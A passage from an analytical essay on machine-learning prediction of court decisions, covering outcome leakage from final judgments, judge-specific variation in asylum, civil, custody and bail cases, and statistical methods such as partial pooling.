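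If a model can recognise who wrote a judgment, a pooled model trained on judgments may already be using some of the information that a judge-specific model is supposed to add. Comparing the two would then understate how much the individual judge matters. Any test on published rulings runs this risk, including Zambrano's on French custody appeals.

### The same cases before and after the decision

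The European Court offers an unusually direct way to measure the effect of writing the facts late. In some cases that it does not dismiss early, the Court sends the accused government a summary of the applicant's account with questions to answer. It publishes these "communicated cases", often years before judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues matched them to the eventual decisions, so a model could predict the same outcomes from either the early summary or the facts in the final document. They always trained on earlier years and tested on the next one.

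They tried a support vector machine and two versions of BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to a task. The table gives results for the support vector machine and H-BERT, which processes each stated fact separately and then combines them. The last column is calculated from the number of violations in each test year.

| Test year and model | Macro-F1, facts from the final document | Macro-F1, early summary | Accuracy, early summary | Accuracy of always guessing "violation" |
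|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, support vector machine | 0.78 | 0.66 | 68% | 60% |
| 2018, H-BERT | 0.83 | 0.67 | 68% | 60% |
| 2019, support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.65 | 67% | 58% |
| 2019, H-BERT | 0.92 | 0.64 | 65% | 58% |
| 2020, support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.61 | 65% | 67% |
| 2020, H-BERT | 0.56 | 0.60 | 62% | 67% |

For 2019, H-BERT looks close to perfect when it has the facts from the final document, and mediocre when it has the early summary. It beats the simpler model by 13 points of macro-F1 on the final documents but has no advantage on the summaries. The more powerful model seems to have been better mainly at using what the Court wrote at the end. From the early summaries, both models beat the guess by seven to nine percentage points in 2018 and 2019 and fell below it in 2020. (They trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which puts them at a disadvantage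 on accuracy when violations are more common.)

In 2020, scores on the final documents collapsed too. Medvedeva and colleagues checked document length, vocabulary and the mix of countries, and found no explanation. The results for 2016 and 2017 resemble those for 2018, so 2020 looks like the exception, but it is one year out of five.

Leakage may not account for the whole gap. The early summary contains only the applicant's side, but by the end the Court has also heard from the government and investigated. Medvedeva and colleagues showed that length was not the cause, since the support vector machine did about as well when the final facts were trimmed to the summary's length. But they couldn't separate the effect of the Court's hindsight from that of the government's evidence. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, who has neither in time. The Groningen team had earlier argued that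 the facts section was in effect available before the decision, since the Court sends the facts to the government years ahead. The later experiment is strong evidence that the early and final versions are not interchangeable.

In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe a website that makes such forecasts for pending cases and later compares them with the Court's decisions. Medvedeva reported its accuracy as about 70 percent in one later paper and 75 percent in another. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns users that the site works from partial information.

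### How many prediction papers predict anything?

In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols proposed separate names for three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, which often takes only a keyword search. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by their result after someone has removed the explicit verdict, as Aletras and colleagues did. Forecasting means predicting a decision from material that existed before it.

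Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. They found that only 12, or 7 percent, used suitable data, and seven of those worked from text. They could not tell for three more papers because the data were private. By their criterion, a model can be trained on anything, including final judgments, but must be tested on material that its intended user would have before the decision. Someone deciding whether to apply to the European Court, for instance, does not have the Court's summary of the case, so a model tested on those summaries is no guide to whether to apply.

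The 12 papers report accuracy between 56 and 79 percent. Some of the rest report 98 percent for the European Court and 99 percent for French courts. Medvedeva and McBride worry that such scores make honest results look like failures and so discourage people from publishing them. The scores may also mislead users. ADELE, an online tool for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases, lets people type in their own claims, although its developers did not train or test it on such claims. Leakage also affects hundreds of papers across the sciences, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024).

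Datasets built from complaints avoid the problem, because the claimant files the complaint before the court decides anything. Medvedeva and McBride list one study that reached 67 percent accuracy using plaintiffs' claims and another that reached 61 percent using complaint documents. Without each dataset's base rate, we can't tell how much the models added, but both figures are far below 99 percent. However, complaints give only the claimant's side. *Legal Fact Prediction* suggests starting from the evidence instead, which the parties usually finish collecting before the case or early in it.

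Karl Branting and colleagues, whose work Medvedeva and colleagues describe, tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate or close complaints of misconduct against American lawyers. The text of the complaint gave an F1 score of 0.52, weighted by how common each outcome was, and extra details such as the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55. Adding the codes that intake staff assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. Using those codes is legitimate because they existed before the decision, but they record how an official had already read the complaint, much as the questions at oral argument record a justice's first reaction.

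### Can researchers clean the judgments?

Not everyone accepts that a court's statement of facts reveals the verdict. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) treats the facts as the only input known before a court handles a case, but also defines them as the judges' description of what happened. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon write in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (2023) that nobody has proven that the facts contain clues to the verdict.

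Mumford and colleagues also paid 41 final-year students of law and computer science to read the facts sections of fair-trial judgments and say whether the Court had found a violation. The students were right about half the time. The Court had found a violation in 60 percent of the cases they read, so always answering "violation" would have been right more often. The law students who had studied the Convention did no better than the computer science students.

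If the Court's wording made the outcome obvious to an ordinary reader, the students should have noticed, so their failure rules out blatant leaks in most of these texts. It doesn't rule out subtle ones, because the students saw the verdicts of only eight practice cases, while a model trains on hundreds or thousands of labelled cases and can give weight to phrases that no reader would think significant.

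Researchers can use early documents where they exist, or publish live forecasts as Stiglitz does. For UK employment tribunals, claim forms and case files are rarely available, so Watson and colleagues tried to measure the leaks and remove them. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments and gave their models a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The summaries came from the same project as *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, which had instructed a language model to write them without the outcome. When two human experts read the 1,128 test claims, at least one of them still saw a clue to the outcome in 289 (26 percent). The models did better on those claims.

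Watson and colleagues then used DeepSeek, a language model, to check which of the 5,000 three-word phrases in their best simple model were likely to reveal the outcome. It flagged 200. A model trained on those 200 phrases alone beat doctoral students in employment law who had read the full descriptions and summaries. So a model can score well on this task while learning almost nothing about employment law.

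They also removed the 200 phrases from the training data and retrained the model. Its macro-F1 hardly fell, so they conclude that cleaned judgments still contain useful signal.

The result shows only that the model could predict without those particular phrases. The list of phrases is also rough. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers, they agreed with each other on 73 percent, and the professor agreed with DeepSeek on only 53 percent. Some leaking phrases must have survived, and the model could have used those instead. More importantly, deleting "respondents failed to" does not restore the facts that the tribunal left out because they turned out not to matter. Finding out how much of the remaining accuracy a real forecaster could achieve would require testing the cleaned model on claim forms written before the hearing.

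### The same leaks in human ratings

Developers who test a reward model on held-back comparisons can make the same mistakes. Suppose raters compare four answers to one prompt, which gives six possible pairs. If the developers shuffle the pairs before splitting them, the same prompt and answers will appear in both the training and test data. Say 73 percent of raters prefer answer A to B in the training data, and 73 percent prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each preference corresponds to a score gap of about one point. A model that has only memorised a score for each answer will therefore place A two points above C and predict an 88 percent chance that a rater prefers A to C. That prediction will probably be right, but the test doesn't measure how the model would handle a new prompt.

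The remedy is to keep everything about one prompt on the same side of the split, as Watson and colleagues did with claims from the same judgment. Whole conversations may also need to stay on one side, because if a chat continues from the answer the rater preferred, the text of the next exchange contains that answer.

Raters who write their own prompts may also be recognisable from their spelling, tone and favourite subjects, even if the developers have deleted every name. A pooled reward model could learn to recognise a prolific rater and predict that person's taste. It would then perform better in testing than on prompts from raters it wasn't trained on, and a rater-specific reward model would seem to add less than it does.

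The right split depends on whom the model will have to predict. If it will have to predict new people, developers should test it on raters whose comparisons were all held back from training. If it will only have to predict raters in its training data, recognising them is legitimate, and the fair test is to hold back their most recent comparisons.

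## How much of an outcome depends on which judge hears the case?

Two judges may have different records because they judge differently or because they hear different cases. At the European Court of Human Rights, judges' surnames predicted outcomes at least partly because they indicated which country was accused. If one immigration judge mostly hears applicants with lawyers and another mostly hears detained applicants without them, the first will probably grant asylum more often, even if the two would decide every case the same way.

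Random assignment deals with this problem because every judge in the pool draws from the same mix of cases, so a lasting difference in outcomes over many cases has to come from the judges. But this only allows comparisons within a pool. US asylum cases go to a court according to where the applicant lives, and only then to a judge, so we can compare two judges in Miami but not a judge in Miami with one in San Francisco. Researchers also need to follow the cases to the end. If parties settle, or some judges don't publish their decisions, the remaining cases may differ from judge to judge even though the original assignment was random.

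Random assignment of cases to judges matters for finding out whether a different judge would have reached a different result. Forecasting doesn't require it, because a judge's name is equally useful whether it reflects the judge's temperament or the city where the judge sits.

### Three ways for judges to differ

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three sources of unwanted variation in judgments. Some judges are harsher than others on average (level noise). Judges also weigh the features of a case differently, so that one is harsh on fraud and another on violence (pattern noise). The same judge may also decide the same case differently on another day (occasion noise).

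Suppose two judges each decide the same 100 asylum claims, 50 about political persecution and 50 about religious persecution. If one grants 70 and the other 30, they differ in level. If one grants all the political claims and the other all the religious ones, they have the same grant rate but opposite patterns. If both grant 50 but would each grant a different 50 next week, their decisions vary by occasion.

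A model can learn a judge's level by counting past decisions. It can learn a pattern only if the data record the relevant features and the judge has decided enough cases of each kind. Occasional variation limits the model's accuracy unless the data record the cause, such as the time of day. If a judge has an 80 percent chance of deciding each file one way, no model can be right more than 80 percent of the time on average.

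We can rarely tell from court records whether a decision reflects a judge's consistent way of treating similar cases or something particular to that occasion, because a judge hardly ever decides the same case twice. The 1974 sentencing experiment had the same limitation.

### How much of the difference is luck?

Even identical judges would have different records. Say plaintiffs win 25 percent of cases and each judge decides 40. The standard deviation of the judges' win rates from chance alone is

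√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. Now say the standard deviation we actually observe is 10 points. Variances add, so we can subtract the part due to chance:

√(10² − 6.8²) ≈ 7.3 points

Chance accounts for almost half of the observed variance. It doesn't explain the remaining 7.3 points, but differences between the judges' cases might. Partial pooling uses the same arithmetic to correct each judge's rate.

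A spread of this size can be very unfair to litigants, since a plaintiff would win about 32 percent of the time before a judge one standard deviation above the average and 18 percent before a judge one standard deviation below it. But adding the judge's identity to a model would add almost nothing to its accuracy, because the best prediction for both judges is that the plaintiff loses. Even a model given every judge's true plaintiff win rate would improve its Brier score only from 0.188 to 0.182.

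### Asylum decisions

In US asylum cases the spread is far larger. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges and 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a court. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 percent. Court administrators assign cases to balance the workload, without regard to their merits. Some cases are exceptions, such as those that return to the court and usually go back to their earlier judge, but these seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

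Luck may explain part of some of the study's other figures. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted officers as outliers if their grant rate differed from the office average by more than half of that average. In one regional office, officers granted 15 percent of Chinese claims on average, so the 31 of 52 officers with rates below 7.5 percent or above 22.5 percent were outliers. But an officer who decided 25 Chinese cases, the minimum for inclusion, and had a 15 percent chance of granting each one would fall outside that range by luck about a quarter of the time. Luck could therefore account for some of the 31 outliers, but not most of them. It can't account for the officer in that office who granted none of 273 Chinese claims, because the probability of that at 15 percent per case is below one in a billion billion.

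The same measure makes offices with high grant rates look consistent. In another office, the average grant rate for Chinese applicants was 72 percent. Nobody there could count as an outlier for granting too often, because that would require a grant rate of 108 percent.

That generous office also provides evidence of pattern variation. About one in eleven of its officers was an outlier on applicants from all the countries in the study combined, but on Indian applicants 15 of 39 were outliers, with grant rates from 3 to 88 percent. Part of this contrast comes from the lower average for Indians, which narrows the band, but luck would rarely put even one of the 39 outside it. These officers seem to have disagreed about India in particular. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that they differed on how much persecution happens there, or how much fraud Indian applicants commit. A model given only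 each officer's overall grant rate would miss this disagreement.

### Predicting asylum cases on the day they open

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues trained random forests on the information they thought an applicant would have on receiving the notice to appear in immigration court. Judges had granted asylum in 35 percent of the 602,500 records in the dataset.

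| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict denial) | 65% |
| Nationality and language | 70% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the notice | 78% |
| Everything available when the case opens | 82% |

The judge's identity alone beats the guess by about six percentage points. Some of that gain comes from the court rather than the judge, because a judge's name also indicates where the case is. A "hearing ID", apparently a code for the hearing location, gets 67 percent by itself. That leaves about four points that knowing the location would not have provided. (The abstract credits 80 percent accuracy to judge and nationality alone, but the results table gives 76 percent.)

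These scores may be somewhat too high. Dunn and colleagues held back a fifth of the records for testing but don't say the split was chronological, so the model may have been trained on decisions made after the ones it was tested on. The full model also uses whether the applicant had a lawyer. Applicants can hire one after the notice arrives, so unless the database recorded representation on the day of the notice, the model uses information that wasn't available then.

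In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) trained only on earlier years and predicted the following one. They used 137 features, including the weather and the news, and reached 82 percent accuracy by 2013. But one of the most heavily weighted features was the judge's average grant rate, which they had calculated partly from later decisions. Without features that drew on later decisions, accuracy averaged 79 percent over the years.

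Always predicting denial would have been right in 75 percent of the 492,903 cases. The published table of errors, apparently from the version of the model that still used later decisions, gives an accuracy of 78 percent. So the model beat the guess by only three or four points, while the one Dunn and colleagues built, with far less information, beat the equivalent guess by seventeen. The comparison is rough, since the datasets have different grant rates and the early forecasts had few past cases to learn from. Still, we would expect a smaller gain if judges, or the cases they hear, change from year to year.

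Asylum grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent among immigration judges in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent among those in New York, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a nonprofit research project that publishes data on the immigration courts. These rates cover up to six years ending in August 2025. The judges at the two ends of each range may not have served in the same years. The national grant rate fell from 38 percent in August 2024 to 19 percent a year later, so a judge who started recently would have a low average even if they decided cases just as their colleagues did.

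TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that the asylum grant rate was 5.5 percent by June 2026. This was partly because the judges had changed. The Trump administration removed judges with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, and only 43 percent of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026 had been serving before Trump returned to office. But the judges who stayed also denied asylum more often. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with a median increase of 28 percentage points.

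A judge's denial rate is therefore not fixed. TRAC notes that government policy and the mix of cases a judge hears also affect denial rates, so we can't tell how much these judges changed their minds. Whatever the cause, a model trained on their earlier records would have predicted too many grants. And since judges refuse asylum in 94 percent of cases, a model can be only slightly more accurate than always predicting denial, however much data it has on each judge.

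### Ordinary civil lawsuits

Most court cases are less politically charged than asylum claims. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil cases in the US federal trial courts, going back to 1880, and the records of 2,394 judges. Plaintiffs won about 25 percent of the cases. For each judge, they tested whether the plaintiffs' win rate was further from 25 percent than chance would explain. The test flagged 38 percent of judges, whereas they had set it to flag about 10 percent if all judges were identical.

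Chance can't explain that, but differences between the cases might. The test uses the same 25 percent plaintiff win rate for a Boston judge in the 1950s and a San Francisco judge in the 2010s. Suppose all judges were identical, but half worked in places and periods where plaintiffs win 34 percent of cases and half where they win 16 percent. With 47 cases each, the average in this dataset, the test would flag about 39 percent of the judges. A spread of about ten percentage points in judges' true plaintiff win rates is enough to produce the result, whatever its source.

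Mahari and Lera acknowledge that location and date may explain part of the result, and their regressions suggest that these effects are large. In civil rights cases, their estimates imply that a 25 percent win rate in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, would correspond to about 15 percent in the Fourth, which covers part of the Southeast. Win rates also differ by type of case, and in most types they have fallen over time. A fairer test would compare each judge with colleagues in the same court, in the same years and on the same type of case.

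The regressions are a partial version of that test. Mahari and Lera ran one for each of six case types, adjusting for circuit and date, and the judge's past win rate still predicted the outcome in all of them. In civil rights cases, a past win rate one standard deviation higher would raise a 25 percent chance of winning to about 32 percent, and in contract cases to about 28 percent. This is better evidence of lasting differences between judges than the 38 percent figure. However, the twelve circuits contain 94 trial courts, so a judge's past win rate may partly reflect differences between local courts.

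Random assignment would make caseloads comparable only among judges in the same court. Mahari and Lera checked for random assignment by comparing the types of case each judge received with the mix in the same circuit and decade, and found significant deviations in under one percent of 18,355 comparisons. This suggests that large imbalances were rare. But with a few dozen cases per judge in each decade, and a strict correction for the number of tests, they could easily have missed moderate ones.

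Assigning cases to judges at random also doesn't guarantee a representative sample of each judge's decisions. The dataset contains only cases with an opinion in the published law reports, and it excludes those in which a language model couldn't confidently identify the winner. If two judges rule identically but one publishes opinions mainly when dismissing claims, that judge will look hostile to plaintiffs.

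### Can a judge's early citations predict later rulings?

Mahari and Lera also trained models to predict individual cases from facts about the judge, such as gender, workload, past win rate and the party of the president who appointed them. On test data with equal numbers of plaintiff wins and losses, accuracy ranged from 56 to 65 percent, depending on the type of case. They compare this with 50 percent for guessing, but the models also received the circuit and the date, so the right comparison would be a model given only those two facts. In the real caseload, always predicting that the plaintiff loses would be right 75 percent of the time.

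They then replaced the biography with a judge embedding, a list of 30 learned numbers that stands for one judge. To make it, they counted how often the judge cited each of the most popular precedents in the first 10 percent of the judge's cases, then compressed the counts. The embedding predicted the judge's later cases about as well as the biography did. For example, judges who often cited *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett*, a 1986 decision that made it easier to end a lawsuit before trial, tended to have low plaintiff win rates in civil rights cases.

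The citations may well capture a judge's outlook. They also reflect when the judge started, since nobody could cite *Celotex* before 1986, and probably the kinds of dispute that came up in that court.

Mahari and Lera claim that for 6 to 8 percent of judges, early citations predict rulings across all their cases. They tested 224 judges one at a time, again with equal numbers of plaintiff wins and losses for each judge. The model did significantly better than 50 percent for 22 judges and significantly worse for two, whereas chance would give about eleven of each. They arrived at 6 to 8 percent after correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that a small group of judges systematically sides with or against plaintiffs.

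The test can't support that conclusion. A judge's early citations are the same in every one of that judge's later cases. If the embedding led the model to treat a judge as hostile to plaintiffs, the model would predict a loss every time and be right half the time, since half of the test cases are losses. To score above 50 percent, it needs inputs that vary from case to case, and the only ones it has are the date and the type of case. The result may mean that some judges' rulings changed over time or differed between types of case in a way the model could anticipate. It doesn't show whether those judges lean towards one side overall, because balancing wins and losses removed that difference.

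### Hungry judges and the order of cases

The best-known evidence that a judge's decisions vary from one occasion to another comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time at the start of each session and almost never at the end.

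If hunger or fatigue made the board refuse more prisoners before breaks, a prisoner's place in the queue would greatly affect the outcome. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect persisted when they took representation into account. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to argue that they had overestimated its size. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end the session with a run of quick refusals.

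To settle this dispute, the order of cases within the day would have to be random, not just the assignment of judges. Until someone shows that the order was random, the study is weak evidence about hunger. It is also hard to believe that hunger alone caused a drop from 65 percent to nearly zero.

In asylum courts, Chen and Eagel found the opposite pattern, with grant rates rising just before lunch and again at the end of the day. The same objection applies, since courts may schedule different kinds of case at different hours. A case's place in the day also hardly helped their model, receiving 0.2 percent of the total weight, compared with 2 percent for the weather.

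A judge's previous decision may also influence the next one. Chen's *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law* cites his finding with Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue that asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they granted the one before. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. In Chen and Eagel's data, a grant was more likely after several recent grants, but the two findings can both be true. Recent grants are a sign of a lenient judge, and each judge may still lean slightly against repeating the last decision. A model can learn this kind of variation because the previous decision is on record, but a shift of two points will seldom change which outcome it predicts.

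### Does an unpredictable judge not care?

Chen suggests that when a model predicts poorly, the judge may be "indifferent", meaning that the facts of the case don't push the judge strongly towards either outcome. Irrelevant influences, such as the weather or the previous case, would then be more likely to affect the decision. If he is right, a court could use low predictability to find the cases where bias is most likely.

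But a model also predicts poorly when it lacks the facts that mattered to the judge. An asylum database records nationality but not whether the applicant's story was convincing, so a judge who listens carefully to every story will look erratic under a model that uses only nationality. In the data of Dunn and colleagues, the less predictable judges held more hearings per case, which looks more like attention than indifference. Dunn and colleagues, who include Chen, worry instead about judges whose decisions a model can predict before they have heard anything. Such judges may have made up their minds in advance, although a judge who refuses nearly everyone is easy to predict whatever the reason for the refusals.

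A more direct test would check whether irrelevant factors have a larger effect in the cases that a model finds hard, but even that wouldn't be conclusive. Suppose a distraction multiplies the odds of a grant by 1.22 in every case. It would raise a 50 percent chance to 55 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to about 96 percent. A small influence like this changes the probability most in close cases, including those that a judge found close after weighing the evidence carefully.

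## Should each judge have a separate model?

A model trained on one judge's decisions can learn that judge's habits, but it has far fewer cases to learn from than a model that pools judges and ignores their differences. Researchers predicting the Supreme Court's 2002 term could fit a decision tree to each justice because the same nine justices had decided 628 cases together. The federal trial judges that Mahari and Lera studied have 47 cases each on average. If a model has to learn how a judge treats four kinds of case, that leaves about twelve of each. When plaintiffs win 25 percent of the time, chance alone gives the win rate over twelve cases a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

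The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, contrasts complete pooling, which assumes that every unit is the same, with no pooling, which assumes that the units are unrelated. Partial pooling falls between these and estimates from the data how similar the units are. For judges, this means combining each judge's own record with the group's and giving the judge's record more weight as it grows.

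### Partial pooling with numbers

Suppose plaintiffs won 16 of a judge's 40 cases, or 40 percent, in a court where they win 25 percent overall. The judge may favour plaintiffs more than other judges do, or the plaintiffs may have been lucky. How far to trust the record depends on how much judges really differ compared with how much luck affects a 40-case record.

Economists use partial pooling to estimate the effects of individual teachers, hospitals and judges, as Walters (2024) describes in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*. His slides on *Empirical Bayes Methods* give the formula:

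weight on own record = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

The rest of the weight goes to the group average. In the earlier example of win rates, the true spread between judges was 7.3 percentage points and the spread from chance over 40 cases was 6.8 points. The variances are the squares of these, about 53 and 47, so the judge's record gets a weight of 0.53. The best estimate of the judge's true win rate for plaintiffs is then

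0.53 × 40% + 0.47 × 25% ≈ 33%

The table shows how the estimate for a judge with an observed rate of 40 percent changes with the length of the record. The last column gives the remaining uncertainty as a standard deviation.

| Cases decided | Weight on own record | Best estimate | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 0.22 | 28% | 6.4 points |
| 40 | 0.53 | 33% | 5.0 points |
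| 400 | 0.92 | 39% | 2.1 points |

For n cases, the judge's own record gets a weight of roughly n / (n + 35), so it counts as much as the group average at about 35 cases. The more the judges differ, the fewer cases this takes. If the true spread were only 3 points, it would take about 210 cases. If it were 25 points around an average of 35 percent, as might be true of asylum judges, four cases would be enough.

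In a baseball example from Stan, the best of 18 players had a batting average of .400 after 45 attempts, and the average for all 18 was .265. These figures look almost the same as the judge's record, but chance alone would produce nearly all of the spread among the players, so the formula puts the best estimate for the top player between .27 and .28.

*Posterior Average Effects* (2019) shows that partially pooled estimates vary less than the true values, while raw averages vary more. In our example, the standard deviation is 10 points for the raw win rates, 7.3 for the true ones and 5.3 for the partially pooled estimates. Someone who used these estimates to count the judges with extreme win rates would find too few.

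Second, an unusual judge gets a poor estimate. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) calls this the "tyranny of the majority", because a method with a low average error across a group may be inaccurate for one member. If a judge's true rate were 60 percent, the estimate after 40 cases would typically be about 44 percent.

The same method can estimate how a judge responds to particular kinds of case, as well as the judge's overall level. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), the "judges" are people who rate research papers. The model gives each of them a severity and a weight for each characteristic of a paper, and partially pools both. It assumes that severity is uncorrelated with the weights, so a lenient and a severe assessor may value the same things. A court version could start by assuming that a judge treats fraud as other judges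 do, then rely more on the judge's own decisions as the judge hears more fraud cases.

### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano compared fully separate models with a pooled one. He chose child custody because French law lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't specify how much each should count. His data cover 18,937 rulings from 10,306 appeal cases, with one ruling per child. The child lived with the mother in 67 percent of rulings and with the father in 22 percent, and the parents shared custody in the rest.

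Zambrano used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract 31 features from the judgments, including what each parent had asked for, where the child wanted to live, any history of abuse or addiction, and practical matters such as housing and distance from school. He then trained conventional classifiers to predict the outcome from these features. Each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings had a separate model, and the pooled model used 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. He held back about a fifth of the rulings in each group for testing, and ran three algorithms twice, with different balances between the outcomes in the training data.

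Zambrano reports that the best one-judge models reached a macro-F1 of 92.85 percent, compared with 82.63 percent for a pooled model. He says the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as much data, but his own counts show 15 to 39 times as much. Always answering "mother" would be right 67 percent of the time, but would get a macro-F1 of only 27 percent, far below either score.

However, these two scores come from different algorithms and different test cases. Boosted trees scored 82.63 on 2,376 rulings by the other judges, while a support vector machine scored 92.85 on 63 rulings by one judge, whom Zambrano calls Orillon. The support vector machine got 60 of the 63 right. Only seven of the 63 were shared custody, and one more mistake on those seven would have lowered macro-F1 by almost three points. In the second run, the same method scored 86.54 for Orillon. Thirteen judges, three algorithms and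 two runs gave 78 scores to choose from, and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually too high.

Zambrano's transfer test allows a fairer comparison because he ran every model on every judge's test cases. The table averages his published scores across the thirteen judges.

| Algorithm | Judge's own model | Pooled model | Another judge's model | Judges whose own model beat the pooled one |
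|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 13 of 13 |
| Boosted trees | 81.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector machine | 83.3 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 9 of 13 |

(For one judge, the published scores for boosted trees duplicate those for the random forest, but correcting that judge's own score would change the average by only 0.2 points.)

On the same cases, the judge's own model beats the pooled one by three to six points, less than the headline gap of ten. That is still impressive for models trained on a few hundred rulings. For Orillon, however, the pooled support vector machine scored 88.59 and the judge's own model 86.54.

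Zambrano takes the fall in scores when a model is applied to another judge's cases as evidence that each judge follows individual rules. The small training sets, of a few hundred rulings each, don't seem to explain the fall. On average, a random forest trained on another judge's rulings did almost as well as the pooled forest, which had much more data.

But the claim that the patterns don't transfer is too strong. For seven of the thirteen judges, another judge's random forest predicted their decisions better than their own did. The forest trained on the judge called Faubers scored 92.14 on the cases of the judge called Kochias, whose own forest scored 84.68. Some of these results must be luck, because each judge's forest was compared with twelve others on a small test set.

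The advantage of a judge's own model could also come from the court where the judge sat. Three of the judges sat in Caen at some point and three in Lyon, including one who sat in both. Random forests trained on one judge and tested on another averaged about 82 when the judges shared a city and 78 when they didn't. Some of the Caen and Lyon models did well everywhere, and allowing for this removes most of the gap. The court doesn't seem to explain much, although twelve pairs of judges are limited evidence.

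### Brothers and sisters in the test set

A more serious problem is that siblings may be split between the training and test data. The cases average 1.8 children each. Siblings have the same parents, so most of their features are identical, and they usually end up in the same home. Zambrano doesn't say that he kept siblings together. Each judge's test set is exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up, which would be unlikely if he had split the data by family.

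This leakage would favour the judge's own model. When a model trained on Orillon's rulings predicts the outcome for a child in Orillon's test set, it may have trained on a sibling's case. The pooled model and the models of other judges lack this advantage because they weren't trained on Orillon's cases. Leaked siblings could therefore produce both of Zambrano's main findings, that the judge's own model performs best and that it does worse on other judges' cases, even if all the judges decided alike.

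The pooled model's scores suggest how large the effect might be. In the second run, it scored between 81 and 83 on its own test set, where it may also have benefited from siblings. On the thirteen judges' cases, it averaged between 77 and 79. This drop of three to four points is close to the advantage of the judges' own models. It could come from no longer having siblings in the training data, or from moving to judges the model hadn't trained on, which would be a real judge effect. Splitting the data again, with each family entirely in either the training set or the test set, would show which.

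The features may leak the outcome too, because they come from finished judgments. Zambrano argues that they describe facts that would be known before the ruling, and that simple categories hide the judge's wording. This argument is stronger for what the parents asked for than for whether the father was a fit parent, which may be the judge's own conclusion. He checked the outcomes the language model extracted against 500 rulings he had labelled by hand, but didn't check the features.

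When Zambrano removed the most suspect features, which covered fitness, abuse, neglect and addiction, the pooled random forest's macro-F1 stayed at about 0.80. Removing the parents' requests and the child's preferences cut it from 0.79 to 0.61. French judges may rule only on what the parties request, so a father who doesn't ask for custody will seldom get it. Much of the models' success therefore probably comes from cases in which the parents' requests left the judge little choice.

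Among the features Zambrano lists, practical matters received 9 percent of the weight in one judge's random forest and 31 percent in another's. Separate models are meant to find differences like this. But with a few hundred rulings per judge, the weights would also vary by chance. Training two models per judge, each on half of that judge's rulings, would show whether the same differences appear both times.

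### Bail decisions in Texas

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also models judges separately, fitting a small decision tree to each of 21 magistrates. Magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston, decide whether people charged with misdemeanours may go free on a personal bond or must put up money. They granted a personal bond in 17.5 percent of the 22,361 cases in the dataset. The trees used facts such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of that magistrate's decisions.

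That figure is too favourable. The team fitted many good trees to each magistrate and, before scoring, removed the cases that all of those trees got wrong, about 18 percent of the total. Removing the failures in advance will make any judge look rule-bound. The team also scored the final trees on the same cases it had fitted them to.

Manchanda and colleagues defend the removal by citing a sample of 100 removed cases that they read. In every one they found a form error, charges from another county or a detail missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. So the magistrates probably had reasons for these decisions. But someone forecasting from the same data would face these cases too. The team also did not read a matching sample of the cases they kept, which may have had just as many missing details.

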